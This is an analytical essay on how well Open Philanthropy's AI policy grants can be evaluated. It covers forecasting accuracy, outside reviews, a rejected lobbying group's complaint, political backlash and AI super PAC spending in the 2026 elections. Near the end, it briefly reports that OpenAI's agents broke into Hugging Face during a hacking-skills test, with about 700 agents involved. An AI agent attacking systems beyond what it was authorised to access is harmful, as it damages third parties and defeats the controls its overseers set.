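The staff's average score was 0.217, slightly better than guessing. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would get the same score by judging every event to be either 68% or 32% likely. Prieto noted that untrained first-year volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, had scored 0.21, although on different questions. He also reported that staff made most of their forecasts in seconds or minutes, and he wasn't sure that more accurate ones would be worth the time.

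The true score may be a little worse. Another 487 predictions were overdue for scoring, mostly because staff score them only when a grant comes up for renewal. If these were no more accurate than guesses, the average would rise to 0.230. The person who makes a prediction usually scores it too, and may be lenient about an ambiguous result. Predictions also appear in a document that argues for the grant, so an investigator who wants approval has a reason to sound confident.

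Prieto gave seven examples of the predictions, and none was about a law or regulation on AI. One was a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in two more European countries by a certain date. Another was a 75% chance that a trusted expert would think a grantee's work very good, and a third was an 80% chance that the funder would want to renew the grant. The third is about the funder's own future opinion, so it could come true even if the grant achieved nothing.

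The prediction closest to a policy outcome was that a farm animal welfare grantee would play a lead role in getting more than 20 companies to promise to stop using eggs from caged hens. The number of promises is easy to check, but whether the grantee played a lead role is a question about cause, like whether CSET brought about the chip controls. The person who made the grant would probably have answered it.

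The other 2,843 forecasts may include some about AI policy, but Prieto did not publish the full set. He reported that three quarters of the funder's main areas did better than chance, but he did not name the other quarter or give scores by area. The forecasts' time spans are another limitation, because about half covered two years or less and only 13% covered four years or more, while the chip controls came nearly four years after CSET's founding grant.

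If Open Philanthropy's staff had correctly predicted that a law would pass, they would have shown that they understood Washington, but not that their grant had made any difference. To learn about that, they could write down two probabilities of the outcome for each application, one if they make the grant and one if they don't. They could never score both for the same applicant, but they could score the no-grant probability for everyone they turned down. If those applicants' goals came about roughly as often as predicted, Open Philanthropy would have some evidence that it can judge what happens without its money.

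Nobody who forecasts at this level of accuracy could reliably detect a grant that raised a policy's chance of adoption by two percentage points, which limits how much weight anyone should give to the staff's confidence in their own grants. Open Philanthropy may still have chosen its grants well, because a funder can know which people are talented without being able to put accurate numbers on what they will do.

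The funder seems not to have published an update to its 2022 study. Tereick (2024), in *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program*, wrote that he had led the funder's internal forecasting since August 2023 and that Prieto had joined his team. In April 2025 the funder's page about its forecasts still sent readers to the 2022 study. GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, has since examined its own forecasts in the same way. It looked at 198 resolved predictions out of 660 and concluded that its score was reasonable but it still had a lot of work to do. GiveWell's grants mostly pay for things that can be counted, such as treatments delivered, so prediction is probably harder for policy funders.

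### Reviews from outside

Two months before the renewal, Sempere (2021) tried in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* to judge CSET from its public work. He read seven pieces of testimony, most of them to committees of Congress. Two of the witnesses gave affiliations other than CSET, one OpenAI and the other GovAI, and Sempere wasn't sure how far to credit CSET with the OpenAI witness's testimony.

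He found the testimony thoughtful and good at making complicated subjects clear to politicians, but he could not tell whether it had affected policy. Open Philanthropy had earlier worried that CSET might cause harm by drawing attention to AI too early. He thought CSET had mostly spoken with care, and that expert advice was unlikely to have made things worse because the Trump administration already seemed likely to take punitive action against China.

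Later events have made this last judgement less certain. One testimony he read suggested that controls on the equipment for making AI chips might make a difference, and people from CSET later helped write controls that went much further. Sempere thought CSET's chip research was positive overall, but he noticed that it accepted the idea of an AI race between the United States and China, the outlook that Open Philanthropy had hoped CSET would broaden.

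Sempere also wondered whether Republicans would come to see CSET as partisan, since it had argued for admitting more foreign talent. He suggested checking, at the end of Biden's first term, how many of CSET's recommendations for the new administration Biden had carried out. That would be easy, but it would measure agreement more than influence unless the reviewer also asked which recommendations Biden's officials would have adopted anyway.

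He thought outsiders should perhaps defer more than usual to Open Philanthropy's own opinion of CSET, because the funder might know things it could not publish. This is reasonable, but if reviewers trust the funder because it knows more, their approval isn't independent support for the funder.

Sempere had hoped to estimate impact numerically but found that he couldn't. He also reported significant mistakes in at least three of the ten evaluations in one of his earlier reviews. He thought GovAI's work seemed particularly valuable, but admitted that he was judging its parent institute at Oxford largely by its status.

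Few people have wanted to evaluate these organisations. In *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?*, Eevee (2023) asked why nobody did for them what GiveWell does for global health charities. Larks, the pseudonymous writer of a yearly review of AI safety organisations, replied that he had found it a huge amount of "somewhat painful work" and had never been sure how many people it helped.

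Some reviewers have evaluated funders instead. Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund*, evaluated Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors. He did so for Giving What We Can, a group that encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity. Longview let him see its private reasoning for a selection of its grants. He recommended the Emerging Challenges Fund, and Giving What We Can planned to give it half the budget of its own fund for reducing catastrophic risks. Teles and Schmitt recommended a similar approach to evaluating advocates. Townsend's evaluation gives donors some reason to trust Longview, but no evidence about CSET, RAND or GovAI.

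### The complaint of a rejected applicant

The harshest criticism of the funders' methods came in 2025 from Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small group that lobbied Congress for AI safety laws. CAIP was a 501(c)(4), an American nonprofit that may lobby without the limits placed on charities but whose donors can't deduct their gifts from their taxes. The five largest institutional funders of AI safety had all declined to support CAIP, and it had run out of money and closed.

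Green-Lowe argued that these funders chose their grants by intuition. He had spent five years helping American counties distribute money for homelessness services. Judges scored each application against a written list of criteria. An applicant could earn up to eight points for providing as many flats as it had promised, for example, and up to three for enrolling clients in health insurance. Applicants saw the list in advance and their scores afterwards. He wanted AI funders to use a similar system, but with the right to overrule the scores if they explained why in writing.

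He published the emails in which the funders had turned him down. Open Philanthropy praised CAIP's policy ideas and said its lobbying record was better than expected, but still not strong enough. It doubted CAIP's political skills and concluded that the group's "counterfactual impact" did not clear its "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4) organisations, for which money is scarce because gifts to them are taxed less favourably. It gave no score in the email and did not say where the bar was. Longview was even vaguer, saying that CAIP was doing good work but that there were more promising opportunities than its donors could fund.

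Green-Lowe had an interest in the matter. He also argued that the field had three researchers for every advocate and that more money should go to advocacy, which would have helped groups like his. But we can read the emails ourselves, including one he published that questioned his own group's competence. He also sent his draft to the five funders a week early so they could correct factual errors.

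His complaint goes too far in one respect. Open Philanthropy published criteria that included an applicant's track record, strategic judgement and awareness of risks, and the cost-effectiveness of its budget. It weighed these "holistically", with no fixed weights. The Long-Term Future Fund, another of the five, had its managers score applications from −5 to +5 and at one point required an average of 2.9. It would be fairer to say that the funders had some criteria but applicants could not tell how the funders applied them.

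One grantmaker told Green-Lowe that applicants would game any published target. If a funder counted meetings with congressional staff, lobbyists would arrange hundreds of useless ones. Green-Lowe replied that the funder could score the quality of the meetings too. Scoring quality works well for homeless shelters, because it's hard to fake a clean bed. It works less well for lobbying, because somebody has to judge whether a meeting was any good, which brings back the personal judgement that published targets were supposed to limit. But applicants can only game targets that are published, so a funder could still score every application privately and compare the scores with what happened later.

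A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund told Green-Lowe that no working fund had formal criteria, which Green-Lowe easily answered with examples from other foundations. The manager's better argument was that his fund deliberately employed people with different principles. This matters for hits-based giving, because judges who average their scores tend to favour applications that nobody dislikes and often miss the strange one that a single judge loves. Green-Lowe replied that each grantmaker could write down their own criteria, which seems right.

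Another grantmaker had once wanted to compare projects by how many "micro-dooms", or one-in-a-million chances of catastrophe, they prevented per dollar. He later decided that such estimates were too difficult and that funders had to rely on their best guesses. Green-Lowe replied that funders who couldn't estimate a project's value even roughly shouldn't choose between projects, and should instead fund every plausible group in the best category, which he thought was advocacy. That doesn't follow, because someone who can't tell a good project from a bad one is unlikely to know which category is best.

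Muehlhauser had offered a partial defence some months before Green-Lowe's criticism. He wrote that Open Philanthropy often declined good projects because another funder suited them better, and that most of the guesses he had heard about its reasons were wrong. He didn't seem to see these wrong guesses as a problem with the funder's communication, but applicants have to guess when nobody tells them the reasons.

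If Open Philanthropy had scored CSET, RAND, GovAI and CAIP on the same scale at the time, outsiders could now check whether the ones with high scores had done better. Scoring would not solve the central problem, though, because "counterfactual impact" would still be an estimate.

The funder seems to have used a stricter standard for CAIP than for its own record. It told CAIP that the field now had several groups doing great work, which implies that one more would add little. It is right to ask what any grant would add, but in public accounts of its achievements, the funder credits grantees with contributing to events and doesn't discuss what would have happened without its funding.

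### The MacArthur Foundation's nuclear programme

Foundations outside the effective altruism movement sometimes pay consultants to evaluate a whole programme. The MacArthur Foundation, which had helped to fund the work behind the Nunn-Lugar Act, later set out to end the production of material for nuclear weapons and eliminate existing stocks. It hired a consultancy, ORS Impact, to follow the programme. ORS Impact saw progress among some grantees but no clear path to the goal in the political conditions of the time. By 2021 MacArthur had decided to leave the field, and it ended its nuclear grants over the next few years.

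MacArthur stated a goal that anyone could check, paid outsiders to compare the programme with that goal, and acted on their disappointing findings. Open Philanthropy has not done these things in public for its AI policy grants. MacArthur's actions are much better evidence that it was willing to stop funding than a renewal is that a grant succeeded.

The decision to withdraw may still have been wrong. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and made nuclear threats just as one of the field's largest donors was leaving. The experts whom MacArthur and Carnegie had supported through the 1980s also had no path to an ambitious goal until the Soviet Union began to fall apart and Congress suddenly needed them. Evaluators who ask only whether a programme is on course to meet its goal will tend to close institutions whose value is in being ready when they are needed.

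If consultants had applied the same test to CSET in the summer of 2021 and asked which laws or regulations it had changed, they would probably have found none, as Sempere did. Open Philanthropy would then have had a respectable reason to let CSET's funding run out, a little over a year before the chip controls.

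## Reputational costs and political opposition

Open Philanthropy's grants also provoked opposition. If that opposition blocked or weakened good AI policy, an evaluator should subtract the harm from whatever CSET, RAND and the fellowships achieved. Claims about this harm need as much care as claims of success, because timing alone doesn't show that a critic's attack on a funder made a bill fail or that a think tank's recommendation led to a rule.

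### From a news story to the Senate

Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* on 13 October 2023. The article gave the number of Horizon fellows in government, described the links between Open Philanthropy and the AI companies, and introduced effective altruism as the movement that Sam Bankman-Fried had made famous. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, had collapsed eleven months earlier. In another press report, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, an anonymous biosecurity researcher in Washington called the network "an epic infiltration".

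Seventeen days after Politico's article, Biden signed the executive order that RAND had helped to draft. If FTX's collapse or the article had made officials afraid of the network, they had a good reason to drop its advice before the signing, although the order was probably too far along for big changes.

In December 2023, leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the home of the new AI Safety Institute, to object to its plans for research grants. In a footnote they listed a RAND report on AI and biosecurity as a worrying example of research without academic peer review. They did not name the organisations NIST meant to fund, but *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* cites two anonymous sources who said RAND was one of them. RAND did not answer questions about a partnership, so it is unclear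 whether the letter cost it any money.

Some of the letter's signers supported the institute. Two months later, three of them, Haley Stevens, Jay Obernolte and Zoe Lofgren, were among six members of Congress who requested another $10 million to set it up (Rep. Haley Stevens's office, *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership*, 2024). They seem to have disliked how NIST was choosing its researchers but still wanted the government to work on AI safety.

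Senator Cruz, who was hostile to the whole policy, wrote to the Commerce Department on 1 July 2024 about staff on loan under the IPA (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). The committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* (2024) lists similar requests to three other agencies. Cruz observed that agencies had finished all the order's 180-day tasks while hiring only 150 people for AI roles, and he asked who had done the work. He suspected that borrowed staff had, and agencies do not have to report how many of these they use to the government's personnel office. He accused Moskovitz of paying fellows at the National Security Council, the Pentagon and the Commerce Department. He also cited Politico's article for the worry that such fellows served their funders, so the article did help to start his investigation.

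At the end of July Cruz proposed an amendment to rescind the executive order, which the Commerce Committee blocked by 14 votes to 12, along party lines, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Republicans Suggest Trump Should Rescind Biden's AI EO* (2024). Cruz wrote to RAND in September, and in November he asked the Justice Department to look into GovAI. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) sets out his argument that GovAI, a British organisation, should have registered as a foreign agent because it commented on American rules and lobbied in Washington. He also pointed out that a NIST document on the misuse of AI cited GovAI several times, and inferred that GovAI had helped to shape it. Citations alone don't establish this, though GovAI's admirers draw the same conclusion from them. GovAI said in FedScoop's *Sen.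 Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy* that it was "strictly independent" and would cooperate with the authorities if required.

### The critics' case and the replies

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, told Politico that paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to mask their ties to Open Philanthropy and the AI companies. He asked readers to imagine AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, paying for foreign policy staff in Congress through a seemingly independent foundation. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote Biden's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, feared that Congress would adopt policies without knowing about the conflicts of interest behind the advice. A senator who hears the same recommendation from RAND, CSET and a fellow in her own office could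 easily mistake it for three independent opinions.

Open Philanthropy publishes its grants and Horizon lists its fellows, which helped Politico trace both. But Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy, and busy congressional staff are unlikely to look up grant pages. The full disclosure that Skaggs wanted would take very little effort and would address most of his objection.

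Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, wanted more than disclosure. He thought congressional fellows should not work on any issue in which their funder has a policy interest or draft laws on subjects where their backers could gain. Zwetsloot replied that Horizon pursued no policy goals, didn't screen fellows for their beliefs about AI and didn't direct them to particular offices. He also argued that government offices need experts so that corporate lobbyists can't overpower them. Horizon later told the Washington Examiner that the hosts alone decide what fellows work on.

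Stretton's rule would be hard to apply to Horizon alone. The AAAS also places fellows in Congress and has an interest in research budgets, so the rule might keep its fellows out of science policy. The better argument for treating Horizon differently is that its main donor had invested in a company that its fellows' offices might regulate.

Moskovitz took part in Anthropic's $124 million investment round in 2021. Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, a former chief executive of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and once shared a home with her brother Dario, the company's chief executive. Matheny joined the trust that oversees Anthropic in September 2023, while he was running RAND. Open Philanthropy also gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, a year after Sam Altman led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana.

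Open Philanthropy's spokesperson said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and RAND called Matheny a "financially disinterested trustee". Moskovitz promised to put any returns on his Anthropic stake into philanthropy. According to the Washington Examiner, he transferred the stake, by then worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

The transfer should stop Moskovitz from getting richer if Anthropic does well. But if the charity still holds the stake, a policy that raised Anthropic's value by 10% would give the charity about $50 million more to spend, nearly as much as CSET's founding grant. This probably doesn't influence anyone's advice on AI, since the funder was interested in AI before Anthropic existed. Selling the stake would still have addressed the conflict-of-interest concern more fully.

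Deborah Raji, the Berkeley researcher who opposed licensing, called the concern with extinction "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing". She thought it would draw lawmakers away from the harm AI was already doing through bias, misinformation and the loss of privacy. Venkatasubramanian said that Congress has so little patience for technology that "we get one shot", and that a law about distant dangers might use it up.

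RAND's spokesperson replied that analysts can and should discuss both kinds of risk, and CSET's said that some of its researchers concentrate on present harms. Congress did not devote its one chance at AI legislation to catastrophic risk, since Schumer's group never produced a comprehensive law, and Biden's order covered civil rights as well as biological weapons. It is therefore hard to name a measure on bias or privacy that the network displaced. Lawmakers' time is limited, though, and it is impossible to know how many such bills they would have written if they had heard less about extinction.

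The best evidence that donors did not dictate conclusions is that grantees reached different ones. The two studies of AI and biological weapons that Open Philanthropy funded had conflicting findings, and Horizon's fellows also disagree with one another. However, a donor can still shape a debate by paying many people to study the same question. If the money had gone to research on hiring software, Congress would have heard more about that topic.

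### Sacks and the charge of regulatory capture

After Trump returned to office, some of the critics were running AI policy. In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when companies get rules that protect them from competitors. Sacks also held Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). California's governor had signed SB 53 two weeks earlier. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whose post Sacks was responding to, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Albergotti (2025) wrote in Semafor's *White House feud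 with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that it was convenient for opponents of regulation to treat AI safety as just a commercial tactic.

A month later Sacks claimed that Open Philanthropy's "propaganda money" had turned Americans against AI. He cited polls in which 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms (Fortune (2025)). Open Philanthropy replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and potential.

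The polls are very poor evidence for Sacks's claim, because China and the United States differ in far more than Open Philanthropy's spending. He would have to show that American opinion soured as the grants grew, and soured most among the people the grantees reached. If he is right, the grants affected public opinion much more than Open Philanthropy has claimed.

Sacks made a more careful argument in March 2026, which MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy site, reported approvingly. He objected that Anthropic wanted a "permissioning regime", in which companies would need Washington's approval to release models or sell chips abroad. He allowed that Anthropic's motives might be ideological, but thought the rules would protect big companies from new rivals either way. This argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on motives, and it resembles Raji's objection to licensing,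 although she and Sacks agree on little else. Earlier that month, Sacks had also pointed out that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic. They included Tarun Chhabra, who helped design the chip controls.

### Leading the Future

In August 2025 a group of investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (American political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates). It wants light regulation of AI and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. It started with about $100 million, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave another $25 million between them. Anthropic, its co-founder Dario Amodei and others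 fund a rival network, Public First, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law, and ran for Congress in 2026. *The Influence Machine*, a commentary critical of the network, repeats a claim that Leading the Future wanted to make an example of him. It also says members of Congress were already being advised to avoid positions in favour of AI safety, but this is weak evidence because it is a second-hand account from unnamed contacts. The table's figures for Bores's primary and four of the closest November races come from *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The South Carolina figure includes money from Building the Future, a super PAC with close links to the network.

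| Race | Leading the Future's side | Public First's side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Graham (Republican) | None listed | Graham lost |
| Florida 25th District | $260,000 for Moskowitz (Democrat) | $857,000 for Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won |
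| Montana 1st District | $590,000 for Flint (Republican) | None listed | Flint conceded |
| Nebraska, Senate | None listed | $274,000 for Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts won |

Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future helped replace one supporter of AI rules with another. The same problem of replacement reduces the value of a grant or a fellowship. Leading the Future may have frightened other politicians, but it also mobilised its opponents, and OpenAI's employees were so angry that Brockman withdrew a second planned gift of $25 million (NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*).

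Overall, Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won seats in Congress. Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. Leading the Future's higher win rate doesn't show that it spent its money better, because many of its candidates were in safe seats and would have won without it. A tracker of election spending found only $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, probably in part because it left out state races such as Florida's election for governor.

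Democrats read the results as a revolt against the industry. Bores called an alliance with the worst parts of it "kryptonite for a campaign" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Zimmermann (2026, *Takeaways from the 2026 midterm elections*) instead attributed the results to voters rejecting Trump's agenda after the Iran war and rising prices. Party seems to explain the results better than AI money does. Most of the Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost, and in Florida the Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat the Republican backed by Public First. But Graham lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points, and her opponent had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline", so the industry's help may have hurt her a little.

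The network can't rely on the winning candidates it backed either. It spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries in Congress, wants federal guardrails on AI.

### Would the opposition have come anyway?

Companies usually fight rules that threaten their profits. Leading the Future was modeled on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and Revolving Door Project's *Introducing Our AI Villains Tracker* (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, now OpenAI's chief lobbyist, was involved in both. The project is a left-wing group that campaigns against corporate influence and judges Lehane harshly, but other reporting also connects him with both groups. Fairshake spent $166 million on the 2026 elections, about three times as much as Leading the Future, although the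 cryptocurrency industry faced no effective altruist think tanks.

Cruz would also have found other targets. In his July 2024 letter he complained about the former Google chairman Eric Schmidt, who had used the IPA to pay for his associates' jobs in the White House science office. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) described Cruz's inquiry as the latest of several official complaints about the law. Cruz later made similar accusations against the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that had supported a Texas AI bill. Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds* explains that this time he objected to its use of federal grants.

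The grants may still have helped provoke the industry by making regulation more likely. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act two months before Leading the Future appeared. If effective altruist money helped produce state laws like that one, some of the opposition resulted from the grants' success, and any successful funder would have faced it. Only the extra opposition that came from the funder's identity, its secrecy or its ties to Anthropic is purely reputational.

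That extra opposition was probably small. Suppose a super PAC of this size had a 90% chance of forming by the 2026 elections, and would have had an 80% chance if Open Philanthropy had never funded AI policy. If one formed, the chance that the grants were decisive would be one in nine, and much of that chance would come from the laws they helped to promote. The House Science Committee's letter is a better candidate for a reputational cost, because the members who signed it did not oppose AI safety in general.

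### Votes, appointments and rules

If the association with effective altruism or FTX had changed votes, we would expect some lawmakers to have switched sides and named it as a reason. The committee split entirely along party lines on Cruz's amendment, and probably would have done so even if no member had heard of effective altruism. Republicans also promised to revoke Biden's order, and Trump did so in January 2025, but Cruz devoted at least as much of his letters to speech and burdens on companies as to Moskovitz.

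There is no clearer example among appointments. In his July letter, Cruz complained that Paul Christiano, who was already head of AI safety at the new institute, had worked at OpenAI. Buchanan and Chhabra lost their jobs when Biden left office, as a president's advisers usually do.

Opponents had their clearest effect on a rule in May 2026, when Trump postponed signing an order under which companies could give the government their most advanced models for testing up to 90 days before release. He did so after calls from Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, while some of the technology executives invited to the signing were on their way to the White House (Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*). Sacks reportedly warned that voluntary testing would become licensing in practice and that a later president could make it compulsory. The order Trump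 signed in June cut the period to 30 days and barred agencies from requiring licences.

The sequence is close to conclusive evidence of the influence of Sacks and his allies, but effective altruism is not among the reasons on record. Trump said he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated that they favoured the order, so Sacks could have told him that it served Anthropic. Even if he did, his argument would have been about a company, and its ties to a charitable funder would have added little.

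Polls don't show a backlash against the funder either. The ones politicians discuss are about AI, and they show support for regulation. In a survey of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such rules, 79% wanted the government to test models before release and 87% wanted it to have the power to block dangerous ones. More than 60 Trump supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had just asked for the same kind of testing in a letter. Some of these people might have distrusted the idea if they had associated it with Moskovitz, but nobody seems to have asked them.

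### What passed in spite of the backlash

The backlash did not stop states from regulating AI. California enacted SB 53 in 2025, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois passed SB 315. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws, which Cruz had championed, from Trump's budget bill. In December Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws he considered burdensome, and the Revolving Door Project cites a Bloomberg report that Andreessen's firm influenced the order's text. But as of July 2026 Congress had not overridden the states.

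The opposition may instead have made the laws weaker. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later, and New York's governor insisted on changes that brought the RAISE Act closer to California's law. According to the Revolving Door Project, Lehane wants lenient laws in California, New York and Illinois that would together serve as a national standard. If he succeeds, passing a state law can be a partial victory for the industry. It is again hard to see what the funder's reputation added to the opposition, because the industry objected to the cost of the rules.

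Congress's failure to pass a comprehensive AI safety law is only weak evidence that the backlash blocked one, because Congress seldom passes big laws on anything. In the study of 98 lobbying issues, nothing had changed on about 60% of them after four years. An AI law also needs 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out. Suppose Congress had an 8% chance of passing such a law by the end of 2026 without any backlash against effective altruism, and a 5% chance with it. The backlash would then be decisive in only three of every 95 cases where Congress failed to act, or about 1 in 32.

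### The grants and the incidents of 2026

SB 53 and the RAISE Act came before the AI incidents of 2026, so the incidents can't have caused them. The grants might have contributed, since Berger and Oehlsen say Open Philanthropy paid for some of the efforts behind laws like SB 53.

The incidents explain federal action much better. Trump's advisers drew up the testing order after Anthropic announced Mythos and limited its release for fear of cyberattacks. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR reported in August that about 700 agents took part in the attack. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House accord, which the Associated Press described as a promise to "self-police". It commits the companies to internal controls and an outside auditor but has no legal force.

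Grantees had proposed some of this years earlier. Alstott, for example, asked for independent assessors in 2023. But the administration had revoked Biden's order and was unlikely to return to the subject because of a RAND recommendation. A dangerous model gave it a reason to. If the grants contributed, it was mostly by ensuring that some officials and advisers already knew what to suggest. Safety teams at some of the companies that signed could have suggested the same things.

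Public opinion was changing before either incident. In a Quinnipiac poll in March 2026, 55% of Americans said AI would do more harm than good, up from 44% a year earlier. In NBC's exit poll on Election Day, two thirds of voters expected AI to harm society more than help it, though the two polls surveyed different groups. Voters also rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures that day. Local resistance to data centres has little to do with the catastrophic risks that Open Philanthropy funded people to study.
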